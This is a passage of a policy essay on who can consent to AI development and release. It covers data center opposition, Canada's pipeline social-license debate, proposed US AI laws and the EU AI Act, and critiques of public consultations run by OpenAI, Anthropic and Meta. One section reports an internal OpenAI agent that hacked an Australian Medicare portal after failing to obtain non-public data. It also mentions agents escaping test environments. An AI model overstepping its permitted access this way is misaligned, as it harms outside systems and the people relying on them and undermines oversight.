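Annenberg also compared people by how much they used AI. Among those who had not used it in the past month, 54 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. The two groups differed much less over a local data center, which 64 percent of nonusers and 60 percent of the heaviest users opposed.

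Half of the opponents of AI data centers in Gallup's survey mentioned their use of resources, with 18 percent citing water and 18 percent citing energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining objections concerned AI itself.

These answers may understate the objections to AI. Zoning boards can consider noise, traffic and water, but generally not whether AI will put translators out of work. An experienced opponent will therefore talk about water, even if their main worry is something else. The British government similarly narrowed the question of GM crops.

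Distrust of companies is harder to measure because the surveys did not vary who would own the data center. Relae named a lack of transparency as one of the main trends in the disputes it tracked. In Harwood, Amanda Swartz complained that people deserved a say in a project of that size, and a quieter cooling system would not have addressed her complaint. Developers risk repeating Monsanto's mistake if they treat every objection as a technical problem.

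A town that has heard about a project in time, checked the facts and been free to refuse can legitimately agree to lose farmland and accept a certain level of noise and water use in return for tax revenue. It can't agree to higher electricity bills on behalf of households elsewhere on the grid, which is a decision for regulators who answer to the whole state or region. The town also usually doesn't know what the computers will be used for, because the owner can change tenants and the same machines can screen X-rays one month and train a more capable model the next. Even if all 940 people in Harwood had welcomed Oracle's computers, they would have agreed only to have them nearby and could not have consented on behalf of a translator in Lisbon whose work a model trained there might replace.

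## Who can consent to the release of a frontier model

No zoning board decides whether a company may release the model its computers have trained, and a translator in Lisbon can't attend a zoning hearing in North Dakota. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. When a company releases one, people in many countries can start using it the same day, and it soon affects others who never use it. A teacher who refuses to use AI still has to grade essays that AI wrote. In Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, imagines a line of self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. If those trucks replaced him, he would lose his job whether or not he had ever used a chatbot.

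A frontier model affects nearly everyone, unlike a mine, where most of the people affected live along its roads and rivers. No local community can therefore give or refuse consent to the model's release on behalf of everyone else. Target Malaria would face the same problem in releasing a mosquito designed to spread.

Asking each affected person separately wouldn't work either, because one refusal would block a model for billions of people, including patients who might benefit from research done with it. The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that if everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, virtually everyone in the world should have a vote on virtually everything. Somebody therefore has to decide for others, and the dispute is about who has the authority to do that.

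### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

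| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing billions of test and training runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal was vulnerable |

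Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Three other government systems may have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

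The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or other personal information. But Medicare covers nearly everyone who lives in Australia, and nobody had asked them or their government whether OpenAI could run an agent that might do this. They couldn't object for 12 weeks because they didn't know it had happened.

This agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Even a public veto over every release could not have prevented the breach, because the agent had not been released. A company's use of its own models can also affect outsiders, so any system of consent has to start before release.

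A company could fairly reply that it has to test models to find out whether they are safe to release, and that a public vote on each test would make AI more dangerous. Residents near a virus laboratory don't vote on each experiment. They rely on an authority that sets the containment rules and must be told quickly about any leak. OpenAI's agents could work under the same arrangement, but that would require an authority, and Australia does not plan to introduce its AI safety law until 2027.

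### What a billion users have agreed to

More than a billion people use AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users. An AI executive might argue that the public has already shown its approval by using AI, in greater numbers than vote in any election.

*The Social Contract for AI* (Snyder Caron and Gupta, 2020) is an early version of this view. It treats the adoption of a technology as a social contract, which forms when there is enough consensus in society to adopt it. Society usually makes that decision, but Snyder Caron and Gupta attach conditions, including a purpose that people accept and an awareness of the risks. They warn of a backlash if companies introduce AI in "stealth mode," with little disclosure, or if people feel powerless to influence it. Even though this account treats adoption as a contract, the number of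 users is little evidence of consent until someone has checked what they knew and whether they could have declined.

Polls give a different impression from the user numbers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, and only 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same about promoting innovation.

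These answers do not show opposition to any particular model, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might still welcome the next release if it came with better safeguards. People may also have been unusually alarmed when surveyed, because leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown that month.

Some of the people who worry about AI also use it regularly. Around the beginning of 2025, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They found that 66 percent used AI regularly but only 46 percent were willing to trust it, so at least 20 percent used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

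This is reasonable, since a bookkeeper can trust a model to find an error in a spreadsheet without trusting its maker to decide what happens to bookkeepers. Many people also use AI because their employer bought it or because an update added it to software they already had.

Competition can push people into using a model that they wish nobody had released. Suppose 100 freelance copywriters each earn $50,000 a year, and a new model lets them write faster:

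| | The other 99 don't use it | The other 99 use it |
|---|---|---|
| One copywriter doesn't use it | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| One copywriter uses it | $60,000 | $40,000 |

Each copywriter earns more by using the model, whatever the others do. All 100 therefore adopt it, prices fall, and each ends up with $40,000. Their clients gain from the lower prices, so the release may still be good for society as a whole. But a company would be wrong to cite 100 percent adoption as proof that any of the copywriters consented.

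Other people have given up. In 2015 Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper found that 58 percent of Americans wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little. The researchers called this resignation. Their survey was about personal data, not AI, but it describes acquiescence well. It also shows how a company can have hundreds of millions of customers who dislike its terms.

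People stop using products that don't work, so a model with loyal users is probably worth having for them, given that it already exists and their competitors have it too. Their continued use is weak evidence that they agreed to its release, and no evidence about whether people who don't use it agreed.

An institution can sometimes refuse AI when an individual can't. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Education Week, 2026) reports that the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. A student who gives up AI alone may fall behind classmates who keep using it. A ban removes that disadvantage if their classmates follow it.

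The school boards had the authority to refuse the use of AI in their classrooms, and they did, but they could not refuse the model's release. A school board has no power over what students do on their phones at home, or over what employers will expect when those students graduate.

### Companies, governments or the public

In practice, companies mostly decide for themselves, and the case for letting them is stronger than critics tend to admit. The developer knows the model better than anyone else and may lose customers or face lawsuits if it does harm. There is also precedent, since smartphones were released without a public vote. This arrangement works tolerably well when the harm falls on buyers, who can stop buying, or on people who can prove who injured them. It works badly for a truck driver harmed by a model he never bought, or for the victim of a fraud that nobody can trace to a particular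 model. Competition can also discourage caution, because a company that holds a model back for six months of further testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Elected governments have a stronger claim to consent to a release, because they have the authority to bind people who disagree. For example, a regulator approves new medicines without a vote by patients, under a law that the patients' representatives passed, and voters can replace those representatives. A government can also weigh the interests of people who will never use the product.

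Congress's authority stops at the U.S. border, though, so its approval of a release would not give the translator in Lisbon a say. Voters also choose between parties on many issues at once, and many trust neither party on AI. In the survey that Labow reports, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job. Ortutay and Sanders add that 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. People can distrust both parties and still think Congress is the right body to decide, but a law from politicians with these ratings would not settle the argument by itself.

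Some people want the public to decide more directly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost every mental task. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree it can be done safely and controllably and there is "strong public buy-in." More than 71,000 people have signed. They include the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

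The two conditions together come close to informed consent. Developers could build superintelligence only if scientists thought it safe and the public supported it. The statement also treats silence as refusal, whereas companies usually treat it as consent. Because it covers development, it would apply even to models that a company never releases.

The statement doesn't define "strong," however. It could mean 60 percent in a poll or two-thirds in a referendum, in one country or in all of them. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in and cites a poll. In the organizers' polling, 64 percent agreed with the statement's position and 5 percent supported the status quo, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The gap is large,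 but a campaign group commissioned the poll, and most respondents had probably given superintelligence little thought. The signers chose themselves, like the people who filled in the GM Nation? questionnaires. The statement also doesn't specify who may authorize the release of a powerful model that falls short of superintelligence, as every model released so far does.

### Canada's argument over who may overrule whom

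Canadians have already had a version of this dispute over pipelines. In 2014 the federal government approved Northern Gateway, which would have carried oil from Alberta to the Pacific, after a review panel had studied it for more than four years and attached 209 conditions. Opponents, including some national politicians, replied that the project had no social license. Mining companies had started using the term to manage opposition, but *Social Licence Comes to Greenland's Mining Sector* (Bowles and MacPhail, 2021) describes how Canadian activists took it over and used it to reject projects.

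Critics thought this dangerous. Brian Lee Crowley of the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank, accepted that activists may protest and threaten to vote politicians out, but called it "wholly undemocratic" for them to disregard lawful authorities' decisions as if nobody else's views counted. *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* (2020) also argues that the concept threatens the rule of law. In *Licence to kill*, the Montreal Economic Institute advised governments to make existing institutions work properly instead of adding something so "subjective and arbitrary."

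*Energy Projects, Social Licence, Public Acceptance and Regulatory Systems in Canada* (Colton, Corscadden and colleagues, 2016) includes a chapter for each side. The chapter supporting the regulator argues that only an election or a referendum can show whether a small crowd of protesters represents most of the public or hardly anyone. By this argument, politicians should follow the legal process until then, and change the law if they don't like it.

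The opposing chapter argues that people had good reason to stop trusting that process. A 2012 law had narrowed who could take part in pipeline hearings. When Kinder Morgan proposed to expand its Trans Mountain pipeline, 2,118 people and groups applied to take part, and the regulator turned 468 away. Of the 852 who had asked for the right to question evidence, 452 could only send in comments. The hearing included no oral cross-examination, although the Northern Gateway hearing had included 90 days of it. Marc Eliesen, a former head of the province's electricity company, withdrew and called the hearing a sham. Many people worried about climate change, which the regulator had no mandate to address, and an election every four years gave them little control over a single pipeline.

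Social license alone did not determine whether the Northern Gateway pipeline and the Trans Mountain expansion were built. In 2016 a federal court overturned Northern Gateway's approval because the government had not properly consulted First Nations, as the law required, and a new government then rejected the pipeline. The same government bought Trans Mountain in 2018 and completed the expansion, which opened in 2024 despite years of protest.

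The critics' main argument largely doesn't apply to AI at present. It depends on a lawful authority having studied the project and reached a decision that activists want to set aside. No federal agency in the United States decides whether a company may release a frontier model, so someone who says that OpenAI has no social license is not overriding the outcome of any hearings. The critics' remedy, better public institutions, is a reason to create a licensing process for AI.

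An AI company could answer that people in a free country may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and that an elected president has opposed slowing AI down. This is a serious argument, since a legislature may decide to leave an industry alone. But Congress has not voted to let companies release whatever models they like. It has mostly made no decision, and its silence is about as hard to interpret as a town's. Bowles and MacPhail trace the rise of social license in mining to a period when governments were withdrawing from regulation, and companies and communities both tried to fill the gap. There was less AI regulation to withdraw, but the gap looks similar.

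The defenders of social license therefore have the better case for now, but it would be much weaker if a trusted regulator began to license models. The critics are still right to ask whom the activists represent. Neither the 71,000 signers nor a billion users have a mandate from everyone else.

Designers of a licensing process for AI could also learn from the failed pipeline hearings in Canada, where climate change had no place. If a regulator tested only whether a model helps people build weapons or break into computers, it would be addressing urgent questions, but the process would have no place for the truck driver's objection.

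### The law in December 2026

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The table compares them with the European Union's AI Act and a plan from OpenAI's leaders.

| Measure | Status | What it means for a new model |
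|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
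| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers |
| OpenAI leaders' plan | Proposed | AI companies would agree on capability limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one |

Only the MONITOR Act would clearly require a public authority to approve a release. Under the others, a company could generally go ahead unless someone stopped it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once thousands of people have copies, a government that decides against the model can't get them back. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to ask permission.

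The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. That would help people who never consented, such as the staff who had to secure the Medicare portal, although an American law might not cover harm in Australia. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research and so doesn't cover such testing. If they are right, Europe's law, like a veto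 over releases, would not cover harm done during testing, as in the Medicare breach.

In a plan published on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Their suggested measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

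An agreement of this kind could still be valuable, because a company that waits would no longer lose out to a rival that doesn't. But it would not amount to public consent, because the companies would be agreeing with one another about how much risk to take. The people who bear the risk would have a say only if governments took over the limits and could enforce them.

### When a model behaves well

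Suppose a company builds a useful model that never deceives anyone, helps a criminal or breaks into a government computer. The model would meet Nadella's condition for social permission, which was that AI do something useful. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that it could still lack legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right goals safely, from the question of who had the right to set those goals.

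Abiri's main example is social media. The platforms gave people far more ways to speak and organize, but the public began to ask why a handful of companies should make the rules for everyone's speech. Meta, which owns Facebook, responded with an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions and publishes reasons, much like a court. In Abiri's view, such a board can make a company apply its rules more fairly, but it can't justify the company's power to make them. Frontier model developers are now in a similar position, because they write the principles that determine what their models will and won't say to people worldwide.

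Abiri proposes that these rules come from institutions that people already regard as entitled to make them, such as legislatures and regulators. Ordinary people should be able to find the rules and understand the reasons for them, and anyone affected by an AI system's decision should be able to challenge it before someone impartial. A company could then train its model on principles that a public body had adopted openly. Abiri doubts that one set of rules would be recognized everywhere, and suggests that countries write the basic rules for models with global reach and local bodies add to them. This would give the translator in Lisbon a say through Portugal's own institutions, though a release might then need many separate approvals.

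Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, so the argument shows that good behavior doesn't guarantee public recognition, but not when a company deserves that recognition. Abiri cites research in China which found that people regarded policies, even censorship of online speech, as more legitimate merely because they took the form of law. A government or company could use the same effect to win recognition without giving anyone a say, which Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing."

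Abiri also expects systems without legitimacy to meet resistance and eventually become ungovernable. The history of social media suggests a milder outcome, since governments passed new laws but billions of people kept using the platforms, probably for the same reasons they use AI they don't trust. An AI company might therefore keep its users for years without gaining legitimacy, and its executives might see no reason to worry.

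The argument is stronger as a claim about rights. If a mining company with a perfect safety record dug up a village's pasture without asking, the villagers would have a complaint even though nobody was hurt. People whose work or schools have changed because of an excellent model can also complain that nobody asked them, and better test results won't resolve that complaint.

### Whether anyone could have refused

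The first of the eight indicators is whether people can refuse, and sometimes do. A person can decline to use a model, a school district can keep it out of class, and a national regulator can restrict it across a country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there. The refusal changed the product, as refusals sometimes do in mining. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

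Italy's refusal also covered only one service in one country, on privacy grounds. ChatGPT kept running everywhere else, so it could still affect an Italian illustrator's foreign clients. No public body has a settled procedure for refusing a frontier model on behalf of everyone it will affect, and the United States would have one only if Congress passed something like the MONITOR Act. Companies do hold models back, but a decision a company makes alone is not a refusal by the public. The indicator would improve if a company announced before a release which objections, and from whom, would stop it, and then kept its word.

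The last indicator is whether support survives hearing the downsides. AI has less support than one might infer from its number of users, since most Americans already think it is moving too fast. A fair test would be to survey a cross-section of the public, including people who don't use AI, about a particular release before and after they heard both sides. The material would have to cover the effects on other people, such as truck drivers, because a user who knows every risk to users may never have thought about them.

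Learning more about AI could move public opinion either way. Some people may fear a model because of a film and relax once they learn how the developer has restricted it. Others may like a chatbot but change their minds when they learn that its maker can't fully predict what its agents will do. An ordinary poll can't show which group is larger, because it takes a few minutes and gives people nothing to read.

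The test also depends on what the company has disclosed. An Australian asked in late August 2026 whether OpenAI should keep running its agents would have answered without knowing about the Medicare portal, which OpenAI's security team had already written up.

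## Public consultations run by AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each asked members of the public how AI models should behave. These consultations are the closest thing the industry has to a public hearing. The companies have published enough about them for outsiders to partly check how people's answers were used.

| Exercise | Who took part | How they gave their views |
|---|---|---|
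| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants (2023) | At least 500 people for each of ten projects, under the grant rules | Each project used its own method |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | 1,002 American adults | They voted on short statements and wrote their own |
| Meta's Community Forum on generative AI (2023) | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | They discussed the subject in small groups and answered the same survey before and after |
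| OpenAI's collective alignment (2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | They ranked AI-written answers to selected questions |
| Anthropic's interviews (2025–2026) | 1,250 professionals, then about 81,000 users of its model Claude | An AI model interviewed them |

### Grants, forums and interviews

In May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), a representative group should exchange opinions, deliberate and then decide transparently. The teams could ask, for example, when a chatbot may give medical advice, or whom it should draw when someone wants a picture of "a CEO." OpenAI said the results would not be binding for now, and that it cared more about developing better methods than about the answers.

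Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarizes their experience, which gives reason to be careful about relying on a single online survey. Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and many found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news site, struggled to transcribe discussions because speech recognition software handled Tagalog and other local languages badly.

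One of the ten projects, Collective Dialogues, looked for rules that people on opposite sides could support. Every guideline that its American participants produced, including one on vaccine information, won more than 72 percent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But each session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions at all, and majority voting gave them a result they strongly opposed.

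Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses a method called deliberative polling. Organizers survey a representative sample and give them balanced background material. The participants discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the survey again. In their 2023 forum, most participants found it acceptable for a chatbot to remember past conversations or act like a human, as long as users knew.

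Deliberative polling follows the same people as they learn more, so it comes closer than the other methods to testing whether their support lasts once they hear the drawbacks. In 2025 the Stanford lab announced a similar forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal.

Anthropic's interviews reached far more people. In late 2025 it had an AI interviewer ask 1,250 professionals about AI at work, and then ask Claude users around the world what they hoped for and feared. In an interview, people can raise worries that no survey designer thought of. But the second, larger group included only Claude users, so it left out everyone who avoids AI or can't access it.

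### From a participant's statement to a training rule

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a list of principles for its behavior. Anthropic employees had written the list in use in 2023. The company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, to test what would happen if the public wrote one instead.

A survey firm recruited a sample that matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. To take part, people had to say that they had read news about generative AI in the past four months and had discussed it with friends or family in the past month. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that people in trial runs without this filter were confused and wrote off-topic statements. In a later paper on the same experiment, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) assumed that the filter caused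 little bias, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT never talk about it, so the filter probably excluded much of the public that was least interested in AI but will also be affected by it.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 each. One statement went through these steps:

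1. A participant wrote "Never sexually harass." Participants could add a statement only after voting on at least 30 others.
2. CIP moderated the statements, and this one became "The AI should never sexually harass users."
3. Participants voted, and an algorithm sorted them into two groups according to how they had voted.
4. The researchers scored each statement by how much both groups agreed with it, and kept those with the highest scores.
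5. They merged similar statements and reworded the results as instructions for training. This one became an instruction to choose the reply "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users," the tenth of 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).
6. During training, an AI grader used the principles to choose between pairs of replies, and the model learned to write the kind of reply that the grader preferred.

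The participant had asked for a rule that the AI never do a particular thing. The training method can only compare two replies, so the ban became a preference for the better one. The new wording also judged replies by users' impressions. None of this seems to have been done in bad faith, but the participant might not have recognized the reworded rule.

For the fourth step, the researchers multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement:

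*score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)*

If 95 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.57, even though about 78 percent of all participants support it when the groups are the same size. Scoring statements this way stops a large group from outvoting a small one. The lowest-scoring statement included in the constitution scored 0.723, so a statement with 85 percent support in both groups (0.7225) would have just missed inclusion.

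That cut-off came from Anthropic's constitution. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They worried that a much longer list might not work in training. The precaution was sensible, but it meant that the length of the company's document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

By then, moderators had cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant or technically impossible. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything.

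The scoring then removed the main political disagreements. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good above individual rights, and others wanted it to put personal liberty first, but neither statement had enough support in both groups. The remaining principles were often too vague for anyone to object to. For example, one favors the response with "the most good qualities," and another favors the response that is "most acceptable."

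Before voting began, the researchers added 21 example statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution, to show participants what a useful statement looked like. One was "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." The researchers later merged it with two other statements into a single principle on racism and sexism, and Anthropic's account lists all three as public statements. Most participants would surely have agreed with the example anyway, and the researchers doubt that their examples made much difference overall.

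Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model with the public constitution explained at length why it was real, while the other declined to answer.

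The public's principles therefore changed the model, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed them. They also used the same training prompts for both models, so some of the public's principles may rarely have applied to those prompts.

The two models were for research. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it added one principle from this work to Claude's actual constitution, encouraging respect for disability rights. For the new constitution it published in 2026, Anthropic had help from "various external experts" in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Experts may well write better principles than 1,002 participants who can't reply to one another, but they do not represent the public.

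### What OpenAI did with people's rankings

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports how the company compared the Spec with the preferences of about 1,000 people who could read English, a third of whom lived in the United States.

OpenAI showed each participant 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Participants, who did not read the Spec, ranked four replies to each request and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same replies by applying the Spec.

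People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI concluded that they largely agreed with its Model Spec. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model had earlier been trained on human preference data. It may partly have been predicting what people like instead of applying the Spec's rules.

Rankings also depend on which replies people are given to rank. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a study of 15,000 people in five countries whose preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading AI models. If a company offers four typical replies, it may find agreement only because the reply many people wanted is missing. OpenAI tried to avoid this by generating replies from different points of view.

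The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Researchers and AI models turned them into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OpenAI had said it was less likely to change its most basic rules than its lower-level ones.

One change that OpenAI adopted clarified a rule on political persuasion. The Spec already allowed persuasive political content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the new wording specifies that this permission covers content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party.

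Many participants also wanted more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reported that OpenAI rejected the first and postponed the second. The rejection is easy to defend, because someone ranking four replies to a single request has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a different message to each of a million voters.

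The decision on erotica is harder to follow. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it needed more research and safeguards first. Fortune (2025) reported that by mid-October Altman was defending a plan to allow adult content, arguing that adults should have a lot of freedom in how they use AI. The participants may have been about to get what they had asked for, but they had no way of knowing whether their answers had influenced the plan.

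OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, and admits that it may have misread what participants meant. It could probably have reached many of them, because 685 of the original participants came back to rank new replies for a follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026).

The same study shows how much a summary can leave out. Participants in the original survey had also rated and written criteria for a good reply. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some criteria called for Islamic context, others for leaving out moral and religious commentary, and others for discussing the effects on women. OpenAI's researchers, working with a language model, reduced the criteria for each request to at most four highly rated, mutually compatible ones. For this request, they kept the effects on gender equality and dropped the Islamic context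 and the request to avoid commentary.

Hitzig and colleagues also published the full list, and they acknowledge that the short one often reflects the dominant views among participants. Another weakness of the ratings is that each criterion a participant wrote was rated only by the person who wrote it, because nobody else saw it. Even so, when the researchers scored new replies by these criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. So far the criteria are a tool for measuring models, and OpenAI has not promised to follow them.

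### What the companies did not ask

None of these consultations gave the public a say in whether a company should build or release a particular model, or how soon it should release the next one. In GM Nation?, people could at least discuss whether Britain should grow genetically modified crops.

OpenAI said from the start, in its 2023 call for proposals, that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight." It limited the grants to model behavior because researchers can change a model's behavior as the public suggests and compare the two versions, but can't run a similar comparison on a decision to release a model worldwide. This is a good reason to begin with behavior, but it doesn't justify leaving deployment decisions out of later consultations.

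Some participants in Anthropic's exercise raised questions beyond how a chatbot should behave. One wanted to keep AI from people with a criminal record. The moderators removed this proposal, which was about who should have access to AI, something a chatbot's constitution can't control.

The public constitution reflects other concerns in a weaker form. Its seventh principle favors the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." Somebody who feared that AI would gain power over people might have wanted a new law or slower development, but the process could only make a chatbot sound less controlling.

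Huang and colleagues say that their method does not cover a company's organizational and governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting from them. A company that published 75 principles from the public might sincerely believe it had consulted people about AI, when it had asked them only about its chatbot's replies.

### Participation-washing

In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in machine learning, in which an organization uses people's involvement to make a project look fair without giving them any real influence. They also pointed out that AI already depends on a great deal of participation that isn't called participation, such as labeling images. OpenAI listed participation-washing among the dangers it wanted its grant applicants to address.

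For a 2023 paper, Lara Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 12 practitioners and experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees mostly believed in it, but said that it was expensive, that it happened in isolated parts of a company, and that companies had little incentive to be open about it. Groves and colleagues concluded that participants got no power to make decisions. Twelve interviews can't show how common this is, but they help explain how sincere researchers can end up running a consultation that changes little.

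Defenders of the exercises can reasonably reply that early experiments have to start small, and CIP described its work with Anthropic as a pilot. They can also point out that some input changed products, though the changes amounted to only a principle in Claude's constitution and some wording in the Model Spec. Most companies in other industries publish far less about what they did with public comments.

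About 1,000 people took part in Anthropic's public consultation in 2023, and about 1,000 in OpenAI's in 2025. That is enough for a decent survey, so the number of participants matters less than their authority, which was no greater in 2025 than in 2023. In both years, the company's staff could set aside anything they disagreed with.

How a company describes a consultation also matters. Huang and colleagues avoid presenting their results as the will of the American public, and OpenAI's 2025 report lists many limitations. But elsewhere OpenAI describes collective alignment as helping to "keep humanity in control of how AI is used." This claim comes closest to participation-washing, because a survey can't keep humanity in control if OpenAI's reviewers may reject its results.

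Two of the eight indicators are most useful for judging these exercises. One is whether the people affected choose their own representatives, and none of the exercises meets it. Unlike an election, a representative sample can include people who would never run for office, but the companies decided whom to sample. Anthropic's exercise covered only the United States, partly because several of the researchers lived there. The participants also had no one who could object on their behalf when the wording changed.

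The exercises differ more on the other indicator, whether people's input changes the project in a way that others can trace.

| Exercise | What outsiders can trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants | A new team at OpenAI to work on public input, but no new rule | Research on methods, which is how OpenAI described it |
| Anthropic's public constitution | Nearly every step, and one principle in Claude's constitution | The best record, with a small effect on the product |
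| Meta's Community Forum | How people's opinions changed, but not which of Meta's decisions depended on them | The best discussion, with no clear link to a decision |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Changes in wording, and reasons for two refusals | A real consultation in which OpenAI kept the last word |
| Anthropic's interviews | What users hope for and fear | Useful research on customers, but not a consultation about a decision |

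Even the best of these consultations would be on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder, where people advise and somebody else decides. A company could improve on this without giving up control of its model. For example, it could say beforehand what level of support would change a rule, and ask the same participants afterward whether the new wording is what they meant.

### A constitution written by the public

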